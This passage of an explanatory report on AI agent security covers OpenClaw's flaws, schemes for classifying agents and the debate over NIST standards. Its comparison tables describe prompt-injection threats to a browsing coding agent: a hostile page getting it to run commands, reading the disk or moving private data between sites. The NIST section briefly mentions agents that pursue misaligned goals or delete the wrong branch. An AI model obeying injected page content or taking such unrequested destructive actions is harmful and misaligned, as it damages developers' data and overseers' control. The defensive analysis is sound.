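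Web pages can also threaten OpenClaw, even though browsing isn't its main purpose. One of its flaws, CVE-2026-25253 (severity 8.8 out of 10), allowed cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a hostile website uses a visitor's browser to connect to another program that trusts that browser. By April 2026, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw.

Li, Shu and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's most serious vulnerabilities came from the features that made it easy to use, namely the messaging interface, the single program with access to the whole system, and the marketplace where anyone could publish. The project had more than 1,800 contributors by late April, but during its rapid early growth it had no security response team and didn't require a review of skills before publication. A regulator that wrote rules for each kind of product would have struggled to keep up,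 since OpenClaw became widely known within days and more than 50 derivatives followed.

### Sorting agents by their properties

A classification can instead describe an agent's properties. In a survey of 128 papers, Kim and colleagues use seven dimensions, each running from least to most flexible. They argue that more flexibility generally gives attackers more ways to attack. The last column of this table applies these dimensions to a coding agent like those Forever tested.

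| Dimension | Least flexible | Most flexible | Coding agent with a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No outside data | Any outside data | Most flexible: repositories and web pages |
| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Any sensitive data | Most flexible: the developer's files and keys |
| Workflow | Simple chat | The model decides the steps | Most flexible |
| Action | Text replies only | Looking things up and changing things | Most flexible: edits files and runs commands |
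| Memory | None | Kept between sessions | Depends on the product and its settings |
| Tools | None | Any tool | Most flexible if the developer can add tool servers |
| User interface | Text only | Web pages the user can operate | Most flexible: the built-in browser |

ASTELD has six axes: architecture, security posture, how tools connect, how the agent carries out tasks, its autonomy and human control, and where it runs. The coding agent's profile would show that it runs on the developer's machine and that a person approves some of its actions, neither of which has a separate dimension in Kim and colleagues' scheme. However, ASTELD has no separate axis for untrusted input or access to private data, which matter most for theft by prompt injection.

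Li, Shu and colleagues tested ASTELD on eight agent platforms, and each received a different profile. But six axes with three values each allow 729 profiles, so a scheme could easily separate eight platforms without describing their risks well. More usefully, they found that none of the eight both ran mainly on the user's own machine and had security suitable for a large company. They also found that OpenClaw's derivatives mostly changed its security, execution and deployment, which suggests that other developers found the original lacking in those areas.

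One of the axes is a judgement about security, so a company that wants to know whether an agent is secure would have to answer much of that question before it could complete the profile.

### One coding agent, classified both ways

A security team that has to approve the coding agent in the table could use a checklist for local coding agents, a checklist for browsing agents, or the seven dimensions. The next table compares what the team would learn from each about the three kinds of flaw Forever found and about the leaks between websites that affect browsing agents.

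| Threat | Local coding agent checklist | Browsing agent checklist | Seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page gets the agent to run a command | Covers dangerous commands, but not a page that can write in the agent's input box | Covers hostile pages, but not the command shell | Cover it: the agent reads anything and can execute commands |
| A local page reads the whole disk | Misses it, because the page reads the files without the agent running a command | Misses it, because an ordinary browser prevents this | Show how much data is at risk, but not that a page can reach it |
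| A sign-in page shows a false address | Misses it | Covers deceptive pages, but assumes that the address bar is correct | Show that a richer interface adds risk, but not this flaw |
| The agent copies private data from one website to another | Misses it | Covers it | Show access to private data and untrusted pages, but not the boundary between sites |

If the team classifies the product as a coding agent, it misses most of what can go wrong in the browser. Using both checklists is better, and would probably have led someone to ask what happens when a hostile page reaches an agent with a shell. But neither list includes the local page that reads the disk. This threat exists only in the combined product, because an ordinary browser wouldn't allow it and a coding agent without a browser has no page to open.

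The seven dimensions show straight away that the agent combines untrusted input, private data and the power to act, as Meta's Rule of Two would. But they record what an agent can do, not how well its maker has built it. Cursor would have had the same scores before and after it fixed its flaw. Codex and VS Code would score alike on access to files, although only VS Code tried to limit what a local page could read. If most popular coding agents are near the top of every scale, the scores can't help a buyer choose between them.

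The team could use the properties to decide how much testing an agent needs, and the checklists to decide what to test first. It would still have to test the finished product, because the flaws in VS Code and Claude Desktop came from one kind of script that their makers forgot to restrict.

### Anthropic's case against fixing designs early

The same question came up when the US government considered standards for agents. In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which asked how threats vary with the model, the software around it, its tools, where it runs and what people use it for. The questions distinguished agents by these properties more than by type of product, except for a separate question about multi-agent systems. The request covered agents that can make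 lasting changes outside themselves, but not chatbots or retrieval systems that don't act autonomously.

Anthropic wrote that policy "should not ossify specific design paradigms". It argues that the five kinds of agent have different relationships to the user and need different controls. Nobody yet knows which designs will be the easiest to secure, and new kinds will probably appear. A rule that requires today's best design could therefore prevent a better one and slow the adoption of a valuable technology. Anthropic thinks this applies most strongly to multi-agent systems, for which the field can hardly describe best practices yet, let alone require them.

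Approval prompts show why it can be risky for a rule to require a specific control. In an experiment by Anthropic, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A rule made a few years before the experiment that a person must approve every action would have seemed cautious and sensible at the time, but it would have required companies to keep using a control that often fails.

Anthropic wants NIST to concentrate on shared definitions and ways to measure security. It thinks NIST can standardise tests of a model's resistance to attack fairly well, because the same tests apply to many products. Controls inside a product depend on its users and purpose, so outside standards for them are harder to write and soon go out of date. Anthropic offers its own cautious releases as an alternative to detailed rules. It first released Claude for Chrome to about a thousand subscribers, then added safeguards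 based on their use before releasing it to all paying users.

Anthropic would have to follow any resulting rules, so it has an interest in keeping them light. It also relies on market pressure, since large companies and regulated industries demand security guarantees before they use agents for sensitive work. Forever's study casts some doubt on this, because customers can't reward the more secure product if a vendor fixes a flaw without announcing it, or if two vendors disagree with researchers about whether a flaw exists. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving.

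The letter also describes the threats as largely theoretical for now, but Koi's audit of ClawHub, five weeks earlier, had shown that criminals were already targeting people who use agents.

### The case for common minimum requirements

The best argument for a common minimum starts from facts that Anthropic accepts. Its letter says that companies have an incentive to release products fast and connect them to as much as possible, and that they share no baseline for what counts as secure enough. It lists the resulting problems, none of which is limited to one kind of agent: integrations that pass untrusted input to agents unchecked, agents with far more access than their task needs, and careless handling of credentials.

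A minimum requirement can also specify a result and leave the design open. For example, a rule might bar any page displayed by an agent from reading files outside the folder the user has shared. A vendor could meet it with a container, a stricter built-in browser, or a link that opens in the user's ordinary browser. The rule would apply equally to Codex, Claude Desktop and products that don't exist yet, whether or not anyone called them coding agents. Anthropic's objection to fixing designs early is much weaker against a rule like this.

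An agent's security requirements could then depend on its properties. An agent that can't read private data doesn't need a rule against leaking it, while an agent with a shell and a browser needs several rules. This would also address Anthropic's point that an agent confined to a scratch folder needs less protection than one that can change production systems.

Checking whether a product meets such a rule is difficult. VS Code would have passed a simple test where a local page tried to read a file outside the project, because the folder limit worked for the page itself. Only a tester who thought of web workers would have found the gap. A minimum requirement therefore needs adversarial testing that keeps up with new attacks, which is expensive for a small developer. Without such testing, vendors could meet the rule on paper and give customers false confidence.

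Perplexity's response to NIST is more specific than Anthropic's about what is missing. It calls for benchmarks that adapt to defences, models of how agents should delegate tasks and privileges, and guidance on building secure multi-agent systems. The two companies differ most clearly on the last of these, because Anthropic fears it is too early to set out specific patterns. For actions with serious consequences, Perplexity favours fixed rules that software enforces whatever the model decides. Perplexity sells a browsing agent, so it too has a commercial interest.

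In practice, the gap may be small. Anthropic also wants NIST to define "secure by default" for tool developers and a reasonable review for marketplace operators. These expectations would be shared but voluntary.

In May, NIST published its overview of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The abstract reports wide agreement that agents present new threats, that security concerns hold back their adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. It reports only that commenters "identified" several roles for the government, including guidance on implementation, help with sharing information, and promotion of standards. So there is good evidence that most respondents wanted to build on existing practice, but not that most wanted binding minimum requirements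 or shared Anthropic's worry about fixing designs too early.

The *NIST RFI Response* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, reports that industry working groups had also raised and supported many of its topics. This is another sign of common ground, although agreeing that a topic matters is much weaker than agreeing on a rule.

### What official guidance covers

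NIST already has several documents that apply to agents, and it divides them by activity or type of risk, not by kind of agent. In its letter, Anthropic goes through five of them and argues that each leaves out the agent that causes harm without being attacked or misused:

| NIST document | Subject | What it leaves out, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 | Attacks on machine learning | Failures that come from design flaws |
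| AI 800-1 | Deliberate misuse of models | Accidental harm to public safety |
| AI 600-1 | Risks of generative AI | Misaligned goals, which an earlier draft included |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development | Deployment and operation |
| SP 800-61 | Responding to incidents | An agent with valid credentials that pursues the wrong goal |

Anthropic accepts that each of these limits made sense when NIST set it, because ordinary software doesn't pursue goals. The omissions affect every kind of agent. All seven examples in SP 800-61 begin with an attacker, so they don't cover a browsing agent that buys the wrong ticket or a coding agent that deletes the wrong branch. But NIST included harm from uncompromised models in its January request, so later guidance may cover it.

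NIST's request also names practices that some organisations already use for all kinds of agent, including least privilege and "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the organisation's network. NIST also asked how well agents' unwanted actions can be undone. This depends more on the action than on the product, since any agent can discard a draft but none can recall a payment by itself.

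The May 2026 guidance from six agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre, also starts from a property, the ability to act without human intervention. But a rule that covered only agents with that ability could have missed Cursor's agent, which waited for the developer to press Enter before running the attacker's command.
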